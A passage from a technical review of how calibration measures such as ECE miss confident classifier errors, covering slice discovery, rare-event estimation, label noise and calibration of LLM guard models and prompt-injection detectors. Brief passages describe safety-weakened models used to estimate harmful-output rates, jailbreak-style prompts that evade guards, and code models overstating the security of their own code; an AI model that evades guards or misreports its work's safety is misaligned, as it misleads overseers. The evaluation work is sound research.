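If the test set is already labelled, a developer can look for patterns among the errors instead of choosing which inputs to label. One such pattern is an error slice, a group of inputs that share a recognisable attribute and have a much higher error rate than comparable inputs without it. *Domino* (2022) treats slice discovery as a procedure that takes a trained model and a labelled dataset and returns rules for assigning inputs to slices.

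Recent methods use models that handle both images and text. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) represents each test image as a list of features from such a model, then subtracts the average for the image's class so that the features reflect the main object less and its surroundings more. An algorithm clusters the results, and a second model describes a collage of images from each cluster in five words. The clusters include images the tested model classified correctly as well as those it got wrong, so the developer gets an accuracy for each type of setting.

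Other methods start with possible explanations. *HiBug2* (2025) generates visual attributes, then checks combinations of them. It found about 500 error slices in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. When so many combinations are checked, some will look bad by chance. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers models that find and outline objects in images, uses a language model to propose reasons for failure and then tests each one statistically. *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that a slice may reflect the helper model's biases rather than the classifier's. It needs no separate helper because it works with classifiers that first predict concepts such as "dark skin" and then compute the class from them, but most classifiers are not built this way.

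A slice's description can also be misleading. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) distinguishes low accuracy on 20 images that an algorithm returned from low accuracy on all pictures of tennis rackets without people. The second finding is much more useful, but it doesn't follow from the first. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that models that fail on a discovered slice often do not fail on the complete set of images that fit its description. It is therefore essential to check the description on fresh examples.

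Most of this work looks for high error rates, regardless of the model's confidence. To find confident errors, a developer also has to compare accuracy with confidence in each slice of the data.

Language models can also suggest failures that the data do not contain. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, had people or GPT-3.5 explain confident errors of smaller language models, guess at other causes of failure, and write new examples for both the explained and the guessed causes. In one case, replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" in a film review had caused the error. Retraining on the new examples, which amounted to 2% of the original training data, cut the number of confident errors by 22.4% when GPT-3.5 wrote the examples and by 15.8% when people did. The guesses were evidently useful on average,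 but the drop in errors doesn't show which ones described a real blind spot. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the comparison with people is out of date.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A search can give a rate if the searcher keeps track of how much more often it visits each input than normal use would. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this for outputs too rare to appear in a random sample. Their main tool, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the rare output, then corrects for the favouritism. If $p$ is the distribution in normal use and $C(x)$ is 1 when input $x$ produces the output and 0 otherwise, then

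$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[C(x)=1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x)\right].$$

Suppose one kind of input makes up a millionth of normal use and always triggers the output. If half of the sampled inputs are of that kind, each of them gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, and the weighted average over all samples is still one in a million.

Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models with one, two or four layers would rank a given word fragment first. They established the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The estimation methods they compared could each run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling did best. A method that needs no examples of the rare output came second. It splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second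 part, which turns 65,536 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the output.

Importance sampling requires a known input distribution and a $q$ that reaches every kind of input that triggers the output. If the search misses them all, the estimate is 0. The recombination method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found both problems. Importance sampling often gave 0 for the rarest outputs, and recombination gave estimates that were too high. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

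Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, so a probability of one in a million might become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and they depend on a distribution fitted to the model's internal states. It beat recombination when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, except on the two-layer model, where the two nearly tied. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they would be in a safety audit, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate.

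*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's sampled answer to a fixed prompt is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's default answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. The researchers sampled from a version of the model they had altered to comply more often and reweighted the results, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), such an altered model should raise the probability of every harmful answer by similar factors, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of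 magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

These methods only partly apply to confident errors. They require an event that a program can check, and a program usually can't check whether a label is right, except on inputs that belong to none of the classes, where every label is wrong. A second model could check the labels, but if it wrongly reported an error once in 1,000 cases, its false alarms would far outnumber failures with a probability of one in a million. The input distribution is a bigger obstacle. Wu and Hilton drew each word fragment independently from a known list, but nobody can write down the probability of each photograph that a classifier will receive.

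### Empty searches

Finding a confident error proves that the classifier can make one, however well it performs on average over other inputs. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier has a particular blind spot. If the search would find such a blind spot 90% of the time, an empty result lowers that probability to 9%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

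Researchers can estimate how often a search succeeds by planting failures, as they did by leaving black cats out of the training data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a public collection of 886 test cases in which the weak slice is known. But planted failures tend to follow attributes that someone has already thought of and labelled. For real data, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that nobody can list every coherent group of images and check whether each is a blind spot, so nobody knows what share of the blind spots a search has found.

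Some failures may be impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random.

Once a search has found a kind of failure, a developer can estimate how much it matters by counting how often such inputs appear in a random sample from actual use. If snow-covered road signs make up 2% of that sample and the classifier gets them all wrong, they add two percentage points to its error rate. This works only for failures that someone has found, whereas a labelled random sample can put an upper limit on the rate of all confident errors.

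## How much a finite labelled test set can show

A labelled random sample can bound the rate of confident errors, but how tightly depends on the sample's size and the accuracy of its labels. A defender of average calibration can therefore object that test sets contain too few rare errors to measure, and that many of those few are labelling mistakes. Anyone who gives confident errors extra weight, or searches for them, has to answer both objections.

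### Why a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero

Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, a calibrated classifier may by chance get 76 or 83 right instead of 80. The ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance deviations in either direction raise it. For a rough idea of the size, suppose that $M$ bins hold $n/M$ predictions each, all with confidence close to $p$. Each bin's gap then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)M/n}$. The average size of a normally distributed deviation is 0.80 standard deviations, so a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of about

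$$0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 15 bins and confidences near 0.8, the bias is 0.087 for 200 predictions, 0.017 for 5,000 and 0.012 for 10,000. Halving it takes four times as much data.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias for the root-mean-square version of the error. They simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidence distribution of a real CIFAR-10 network and drew a million test sets of 200 predictions. The measured error was consistently well above zero. With 5,000 predictions, it could still be off by 0.02.

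In simulations, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of calibrated classifiers as miscalibrated needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a true calibration error of 0.02. With fewer than 500 predictions, it reliably detected only errors above 0.10. Many of the differences that calibration papers report are smaller than 0.10.

Gruber and Buettner (2022) show in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that the bias in estimated calibration error is largest for the best-calibrated classifiers. The estimated benefit of recalibration therefore depends on the size of the test set. Calibration error is easier to measure when a model is badly calibrated. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples from 771 test items on gender bias in language models, and the mean ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation across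 samples fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because samples of 500 from 771 items overlap heavily.

In the worked example, the classifier makes 6,000 predictions at confidence 0.98. If it were calibrated, the number of errors among them would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6{,}000 \times 0.98 \times 0.02} \approx 10.8$. Dividing by 10,000 gives about 0.0011, which is as much as the 50 OOD failures changed the ECE. The 3,950 predictions at 0.80 add noise with a standard deviation of 0.0025. A perfectly calibrated classifier with these confidences would have an expected ECE of about 0.0029, so the original 0.0030 is not evidence of miscalibration.

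The confident errors are far easier to detect directly than through their effect on the ECE. Fifty errors at confidence 0.99 are too many to attribute to chance, but in the ten-bin reliability diagram they leave the top bin's gap between confidence and accuracy only 1.8 standard deviations from zero.

### Correcting the bias

Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins and propose ECE-sweep, which uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from one bin to the next. For ten pairs of network and dataset, they chose among three recalibration methods using ECE-sweep, ordinary ECE and their best estimate of the true error. ECE-sweep led to the same choice as the best estimate seven times, and ordinary ECE did so three times.

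The sweep treats any fall in accuracy at higher confidence as an artefact of limited data. That is reasonable for ordinary test images, but a group of confident errors also causes such a fall. In the worked example, the sweep would stop at three bins, because with four bins the most confident quarter of predictions would be less accurate than the quarter below it. With absolute gaps, the measured error would be 0.0047, compared with 0.0070 for ten equal-mass bins.

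Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid the upward bias by splitting the data. On one part, they learn whether the classifier is over- or underconfident at each confidence level. On the other part, they compute

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(p_i)\,(c_i-p_i),$$

where $s(p_i)$ is 1 if the first part suggested underconfidence at $p_i$ and −1 if it suggested overconfidence. If every sign is right, the expected value is the true calibration error. A wrong sign subtracts a gap that should have been added, so the estimate is never too high on average.

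To test this, Berta and colleagues took the probabilities of 176 real two-class classifiers and drew new labels from a fitted model, so they knew the true error. Most methods that used the same data to estimate accuracy and to measure the gap overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials. Versions of the split-data method did so in 13 to 34%, and the default version's median estimate was 84% of the true error. They also prove that no estimator can be right on average for every classifier, even in a very simple setting.

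For a safety assessment, an estimate of calibration error that tends to be too low errs in the unsafe direction. Gruber and Buettner make this objection to lower bounds in general and offer upper bounds instead. One follows from the Brier score, which can't be smaller than the squared calibration error. In the worked example, the Brier score of 0.077 means the root-mean-square calibration error is at most 0.28, a safe limit but too loose to be of much use.

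### The rule of three

A count of confident errors avoids these problems, because it has no bins and no absolute values. If errors occur at rate $r$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since $\ln(1-r) \approx -r$ for small $r$,

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

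If a sample of $n$ cases contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, including within subgroups such as age bands, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The 99% limit is about $4.6/n$. If the sample contains one, two or three errors, the 95% limit is about $4.7/n$, $6.3/n$ or $7.8/n$.

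Finding no errors among 300 inputs limits the error rate to about 1%, but a classifier needs a much lower rate to pass such a test reliably. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5% would make no errors on 300 inputs only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would make none 74% of the time.

A confidence of 0.9999 implies one error in 10,000 predictions. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 error-free predictions at that confidence to show that the error rate is no higher. A calibrated classifier would probably fail this test, since it would average three errors in 30,000 predictions.

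How precisely a test set can measure the error rate of an OOD group depends on how many of the group's members it contains. If the group makes up 0.5% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 inputs contains about 50 of them. Even if the model makes no errors on those 50, the group's error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

| Limit on the group's error rate | Members needed, all answered correctly | Random inputs if the group is 0.5% of traffic | Random inputs if it is 0.01% |
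|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 60,000 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 600,000 | 30 million |

Showing that a classifier makes almost no errors on a rare group takes a very large sample, but a modest one can reveal that it gets the whole group wrong. If the classifier gets every member wrong, one member is enough to reveal a problem, and 600 random inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 0.5% of inputs.

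### What stratified sampling saves

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. A developer who can identify the OOD inputs can label 300 of them instead of 60,000 random inputs. The overall error rate is $\sum_s w_s r_s$, where $w_s$ is group $s$'s share of traffic and $r_s$ is its error rate. Estimating the shares requires a way to tell which group each input belongs to, but no class labels.

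A hospital knows which machine made each scan, so it can easily sample scans from the new machine. Sampling images of unseen subtypes is harder because nobody has a record of which images those are, and Su and colleagues' confidence threshold flagged only 6 to 16% of them. If a detector finds 16% of a group and the classifier is right on all 300 detected inputs tested, that result limits the error rate to 1% for the detected part, but the classifier could be wrong on everything in the other 84%.

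Grouping by confidence is always possible, since the classifier gives a confidence for every input. It saves a lot of labelling when few inputs lie above the threshold, like the 50 at 0.99 in the worked example. But if 60% of inputs lie above the threshold, labelling 300 of them saves only about 200 labels, because a random sample of about 500 inputs would contain as many.

The 300 inputs must also be independent and representative of the group. Three hundred video frames of one snow-covered sign are close to a single observation, and photographs from a web search may be clearer than those from a car's camera. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a study reports zero events, how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for events. For a classifier, thoroughness depends on the labels, because a wrong label can make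 a correct prediction count as an error or hide a real error.

### Errors in the labels

Confident errors are a good place to look for bad labels. If a good classifier is nearly certain that a picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, the picture may well show a dog. In the comparison by Traub and colleagues, for example, ambiguous or mislabelled CIFAR-10 images skewed the AURC. One of the two methods made 446 errors, but its four most confident ones caused the first four peaks in its selective risk curve.

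Larger checks have had more mixed results. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a classifier to find the test examples where its probabilities most strongly contradicted the given label. Five crowd workers then judged each example without knowing which label was official. The next table gives their majority verdicts for four image sets.

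| Dataset | Strongest contradictions | Given label right | Classifier's answer right, alone or as well | Neither right | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 85 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 221 | 18 | 4 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 1,650 | 338 | 37 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,524 | 2,025 | 293 | 598 |

On CIFAR-10, the workers upheld the label in 80% of these cases, so most of the strong contradictions were classifier errors. On ImageNet, they upheld fewer than half. The four extreme cases that Traub and colleagues describe are therefore a poor guide to confident errors in general, although bad labels may well be more common at the very top of the ranking.

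*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that five experts reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet images. In 298 cases, the prediction was right, the case was unclear or the label was faulty. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the reviewers considered 155 of them obvious to anyone who knows the classes. On ImageNet-V2, 47 of 100 sampled apparent mistakes were also not clear mistakes. The reviewers could see the model's prediction and confidence, which may have made them more lenient. They also reviewed mistakes at every confidence level, so the results don't show what share of the most confident ones were real.

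Researchers have found more bad labels as they have checked more carefully. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in 5.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel the whole set and found about 12% of the labels wrong. They found no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8% of the images. This standard test set, which is treated as ordinary data, therefore contains nearly 1,900 images with no correct answer, a larger share than the OOD group in the worked example.

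Shifted test sets also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues looked for images where two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label, then subtracted the rate at which such agreement is wrong on ImageNet. They estimate that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, or 5.6%, are mislabelled. The estimate assumes that the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on drawings than on photographs, which is doubtful. Even so, label errors on that scale are a reason to doubt the ECE of 0.003 that Xiong and colleagues measured on those drawings after recalibration.

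### Effects on measures that weight confident errors

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated against the true labels, but a share $\lambda$ of the recorded labels is wrong. At confidence $p$, about $p\lambda$ of its predictions are right but count as errors. The calibrated size ratio, which should be 1, becomes

$$\mathrm{CSR} \approx 1 + \frac{p\,\lambda}{1-p}.$$

Northcutt and colleagues confirmed that 0.54% of the test labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong. At that rate, the ratio is about 1.5 at confidence 0.99 and 6.4 at 0.999. A test set of 10,000 would have 54 wrong labels, which is almost the same as the number of OOD failures in the worked example and has almost the same effect. The log score is also affected, but less, and the wrong labels can add at most 0.0054 to the Brier score. The calculation assumes that wrong labels are equally common at every confidence level. The effect is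 smaller if they are concentrated on hard images with low confidence.

A measure with lighter weights, such as the AUGRC, makes sense for ranking methods on a benchmark whose labels nobody will check, but less so for a safety assessment, where reviewers can recheck the errors that dominate the score. In the worked example, they would recheck only the 140 errors at confidence 0.98 or above, out of 10,000 labels in the test set.

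Bad labels also don't explain errors on inputs whose labels are clear. A CIFAR-10 classifier's confident prediction for a picture of a house number is wrong whatever the annotator wrote. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 rare ImageNet photographs on which at least three of four strong models made an obvious mistake, and carefully checked the photographs' labels. The best of the other models they tried got 42 right.

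Wrong test labels can also hide a classifier's errors. A classifier trained on data with systematic labelling mistakes may learn to repeat them, and its wrong answers then count as right if the test labels contain the same mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on ImageNet images whose labels human reviewers had corrected. NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones.

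Volkov and colleagues report that a stronger network, EVA-02, had almost the same accuracy with the old labels (91.33%) as with the new ones (91.38%), but the errors were on different images. The reported accuracies imply that EVA-02 agreed with a wrong old label on roughly 1,370 images or more. Re-reading only the apparent errors, as Vasudevan and colleagues did, would miss all of these images.

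### A relabelling study that could settle the matter

To find out how many confident errors are real, researchers would have to relabel the images for all apparent errors above a confidence threshold such as 0.99, and for a random sample of the predictions above it that match their labels. Several trained annotators would judge each image without seeing the old label or the prediction. They would need to be able to choose several classes, no class or "cannot tell". The researchers would then report the share of real errors at each level of confidence, separately for ordinary and shifted images.

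The heavy weights would measure a real fault in the classifier if that share stayed high as confidence approached 1, but mostly the quality of the labels if it fell towards zero. The result could easily differ between photographs and drawings, or between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Re-reading about 300 apparent errors would give the share of real ones to within 6 percentage points. Ruling out errors hidden among the apparently right answers would take more re-reading. The classifier in the worked example has 5,910 apparently right answers at confidence 0.98. If someone re-read 300 of them and found no mistakes, there could still be nearly 60 hidden errors in the full set. Reducing that limit to ten would require re-reading about 1,500 without finding a mistake.

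For ordinary ImageNet photographs, much of the relabelling is already done, because Volkov and colleagues have published new labels that anyone can compare with a network's confidences. However, their annotators saw suggestions from other models, which may have influenced some decisions. The shifted sets still need relabelling. Using a language model would be cheaper, and *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used one to check exam questions that two other models had both got wrong. But a model that makes the same mistakes as the classifier would confirm the errors the study is meant to find.

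## What a safety assessment can conclude from these measures

Even with plenty of well-checked labels, an assessor's choice of measure can change the conclusion. Published tests of guard models show this. These models label prompts to a language model, or its responses, as safe or unsafe, so a confident error can let harmful text through or block a harmless request. The ECE and measures of confident errors sometimes disagree about which of two models is safer. They often agree about guards that fail frequently, and defenders of average calibration could argue more generally that a classifier that does badly on one measure tends to do badly on the others.

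### Guard models in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. It computed confidence from the scores a guard gives to its two possible verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. On one set of prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%.

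ECE varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. Another guard had an ECE of 3.0% on responses written by one language model and 30.1% on responses written by another, so a guard's calibration can change when a developer replaces the model whose responses it classifies.

A high ECE can come from underconfidence rather than confident errors. On prompts designed to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues treat as a warning about its reliability. But if this is the usual F1 score for the unsafe class, at most 13.4% of the answers were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points would have to come from underconfidence. That would be odd for a guard model that usually gives high-confidence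 answers, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

### Thirteen guards in 2026

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which classifies a text without predicting a verdict word. It hides some of the text's words and measures how well a language model can fill them in when the text is labelled unsafe and when it is labelled safe. The guard's score $s$ is the log-likelihood of the hidden words under the unsafe label minus their log-likelihood under the safe label, and $1/(1+e^{-s})$ is its probability that the text is unsafe.

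The LLaDA-Guard paper compares its model with 12 other guards on seven datasets that were not used for training. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the largest version of Qwen3Guard. The paper also plots the confident error rate at a 90% threshold against ECE, but doesn't list the values. LLaDA-Guard is low on both measures, and Qwen3Guard is substantially higher on both.

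This agreement is unsurprising when a guard gives nearly all its answers a confidence close to 1. The ECE is then close to the share of wrong answers, and almost all of those are confident errors. The errors here were also common, unlike the OOD errors in the worked example.

The orderings differ more clearly for the log score, which penalises errors made with near certainty most heavily. The table shows averages over the seven datasets for six of the 13 guards.

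| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard 8B, but its log score is more than three times as high and the worst of the 13 guards. An assessor using only ECE would place it in the middle of the group. If 13% of its answers were wrong and those errors accounted for the whole log score, their typical confidence would be about 0.999998. The log score does not prove that Llama Guard 4 makes more errors above 90% confidence, because fewer errors extremely close to certainty could have the same effect.

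Across all 13 guards, the rank correlation between the ECE and the log score is 0.81, so most of the ranking would be roughly the same with either metric. The choice of test data matters at least as much. A different guard has the lowest ECE on each of the seven datasets, and LLaDA-Guard has the lowest on only one.

The PHTest dataset contains only harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a question about killing mosquitoes. On PHTest, the smallest version of ShieldGemma has an ECE of 0.064 and LLaDA-Guard has 0.151. On BeaverTails, which mixes safe and unsafe responses, their ECEs are 0.424 and 0.142. If a test set drew 95% of its inputs from PHTest and 5% from BeaverTails, ShieldGemma's ECE would be at most 0.082 and LLaDA-Guard's at least 0.136, by the limits derived earlier. ShieldGemma would therefore look better calibrated, even though its F1 score on BeaverTails is 25%, compared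 with 82% for LLaDA-Guard.

### A low ECE with many misses

Average calibration also doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, about half of which were harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, 0.168, but missed only 7.5%.

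Even if a person reviews the half of the items on which each model is least confident, 24.7% of OLMo's remaining answers are wrong, compared with 8.4% of Gemma's. Temperature scaling cut the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of their decisions, so OLMo's miss rate stayed the same.

A more realistic test mix would make OLMo's ECE look even better. Its ECE was 0.063 on benign items and 0.310 on harmful ones, so its overall ECE would be at most 0.066 if only 1% of items were harmful. Gemma's would be at least 0.260, because Gemma is more often overconfident when it flags benign items.

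OLMo may still be the better choice in some settings. Hu gives a formula for the average cost per item, where $\pi$ is the share of harmful items and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\,\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss}$$

The false-alarm rate (FA), the share of benign items that a model flags, is 9.8% for OLMo and 27.2% for Gemma. If 1% of items are harmful, Gemma has the lower expected loss only when a miss is more than about 37 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% are harmful, that threshold falls to about 3.4 times. An assessor needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for this calculation, and cannot recover them from the ECE.

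The exact miss rates also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to the two answers, four of the 12 model-dataset pairs, all involving Gemma or OLMo, switched from mostly missing harmful items to mostly flagging benign ones, or the reverse. The tested models are small and no longer current, so these results are better evidence about the measures than about today's guard models.

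Hu's comparison with four dedicated guards found a similar gap between calibration and detection. The guards had an average ECE of 0.13 on datasets that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Yet Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were on content it was not meant to catch, though those items still had a correct label that it could have given.

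*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports an even larger gap in tests of detectors for hidden instructions in text from outside sources. One detector had a pooled ECE of 0.062 but an ECE of 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas attributes the difference to dilution and proves a version of the limit derived earlier.

As in the heartbeat study, though, splitting the data by the true answer overstates the calibration problem. A fairer check would compare the number of attacks among all the inputs the detector passed with the number its probabilities imply for those inputs. The result is still a serious warning about detection, since a useful detector should give attacks high probabilities.

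### False trust in generated code

Developers face a similar decision when a language model reports that the code it wrote is secure. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models to write code for 100 security-critical Python tasks, with 20 attempts at each of six settings. In a separate request, each model gave the probability that its code was secure. The researchers then ran the code against functional tests and known exploits.

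The false trust rate is the share of all code samples that a model rated at least 0.8 likely to be secure but that failed the tests. It is the confident error rate with a threshold of 0.8.

| Model | ECE | False trust | 95% interval for false trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.254 | 17.5% | 15.8–19.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.414 | 38.3% | 36.2–40.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.463 | 33.9% | 31.8–35.9% |

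Gemini is best on both measures, but GPT-4o-mini has the worst ECE and Qwen has the worst false trust. The 95% intervals for those two models do not overlap on either measure, so their reversed order is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who accepts every sample with a confidence of 0.8 or more has more reason to avoid Qwen than GPT-4o-mini.

The meaning of a false trust rate depends on its denominator as well as its confidence threshold. Siddiq and colleagues state at one point that GPT-4o-mini's outputs are insecure about 33% of the time when its confidence is above 0.8. But they define false trust as a share of all outputs, so the 33% is the share of all outputs that are both insecure and high-confidence. Only about 14% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were secure. Even if all of those had high confidence, at least 70% of the high-confidence outputs would be insecure. A developer deciding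 whether to trust a high-confidence output needs this second figure, which is more than twice the first.

The false trust rates also overstate the number of security holes. The tests counted code as secure only if it worked and resisted the exploits, so code that resisted the exploits but didn't work counted as insecure. The researchers had told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but for GPT-4o-mini, 64% of the samples failed them. Removing those samples lowered the model's ECE from 0.464 to 0.294, which is still poor.

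A good ECE or false trust score can mean little, as another way of measuring confidence shows. For each task, Siddiq and colleagues used the share of the 20 attempts that passed the security tests as the confidence for all 20. The ECE was then almost zero by construction, and false trust was around 1% or less. But every attempt at a task had the same confidence, so a developer could not use it to pick out the insecure ones. Neither score reflected this fault, but a ranking measure computed within each task would have.

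False trust was much higher on 125 tasks that required changes to real software projects than on the self-contained tasks, at 70 to 83%. Only 16.4% of GPT-4o-mini's changes were secure, and nearly all the insecure ones had confidence of at least 0.8. Part of the increase comes from failed builds, which counted as insecure. The size of the increase is uncertain because the study gives two figures for GPT-4o-mini's false trust on the self-contained tasks, 33.9% and 16.9%.

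### When failure is widespread

The ECE rises sharply when a classifier fails on much of its input. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. They added noise to the embeddings of the test comments to imitate an update to the language model, but kept the comments and their correct labels the same.

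At the highest noise level, the ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. The AUROC for separating toxic comments from harmless ones fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, and the model gave 38.4% of the test comments a wrong label with confidence above 0.8. With so many confident errors, averaging diluted them only slightly in the ECE, and there was little underconfidence to offset them.

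Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence without labelling new comments could easily have missed the failure. The ECE would have exposed it, but only if someone had labelled comments after the update and recalculated the ECE.

The experiment is weak evidence about how often updates cause such failures. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated noise may not resemble the changes in a real update. The noise may also have been much stronger than they suggest. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about one degree. But their formula changes each of the embedding's 896 numbers independently, so an embedding of length 1 changes by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$ in total, which turns it by about 31 degrees. A test with embeddings from two real versions of a model would be far more informative.

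### Expected harm in use

If a system acts automatically on every answer above a confidence threshold, the expected harm from OOD inputs is

$$H = N \times \varepsilon \times r \times C,$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs, $\varepsilon$ is the OOD share, $r$ is the share of OOD inputs that the classifier gets wrong above the threshold, and $C$ is the average cost of such an error.

In the worked example, the OOD share is 0.5%, and the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong at confidence 0.99. With a million inputs a month and a threshold of 0.98, the system takes 5,000 wrong actions a month on OOD inputs. If the share rises to 5%, it takes 50,000, and the harm from these inputs grows tenfold. The published ECE is still 0.0020, because the developer measured it on the old test set. Measuring it again on the new mix would give about 0.047.

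The total number of wrong actions rises less steeply, from 14,000 to about 58,600 a month, because it includes the classifier's errors on ordinary inputs. Those errors fall slightly, from 9,000 to about 8,600 a month.

The OOD share is especially unstable for a guard model because some users want to get past it. Someone who finds a kind of prompt that the guard confidently labels safe can send more prompts like it or tell others. Last month's share may therefore be a poor guide to next month's.

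An upper limit on the error rate from a random sample depends on the mix of inputs in the same way. If 10,000 random inputs contain no confident errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 per million inputs. If every kind of input that causes these errors could become up to ten times as common, the limit would rise to about 0.3%. The sample gives no limit on errors from kinds of input that were absent from traffic when it was drawn.

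### Standards and official guidance

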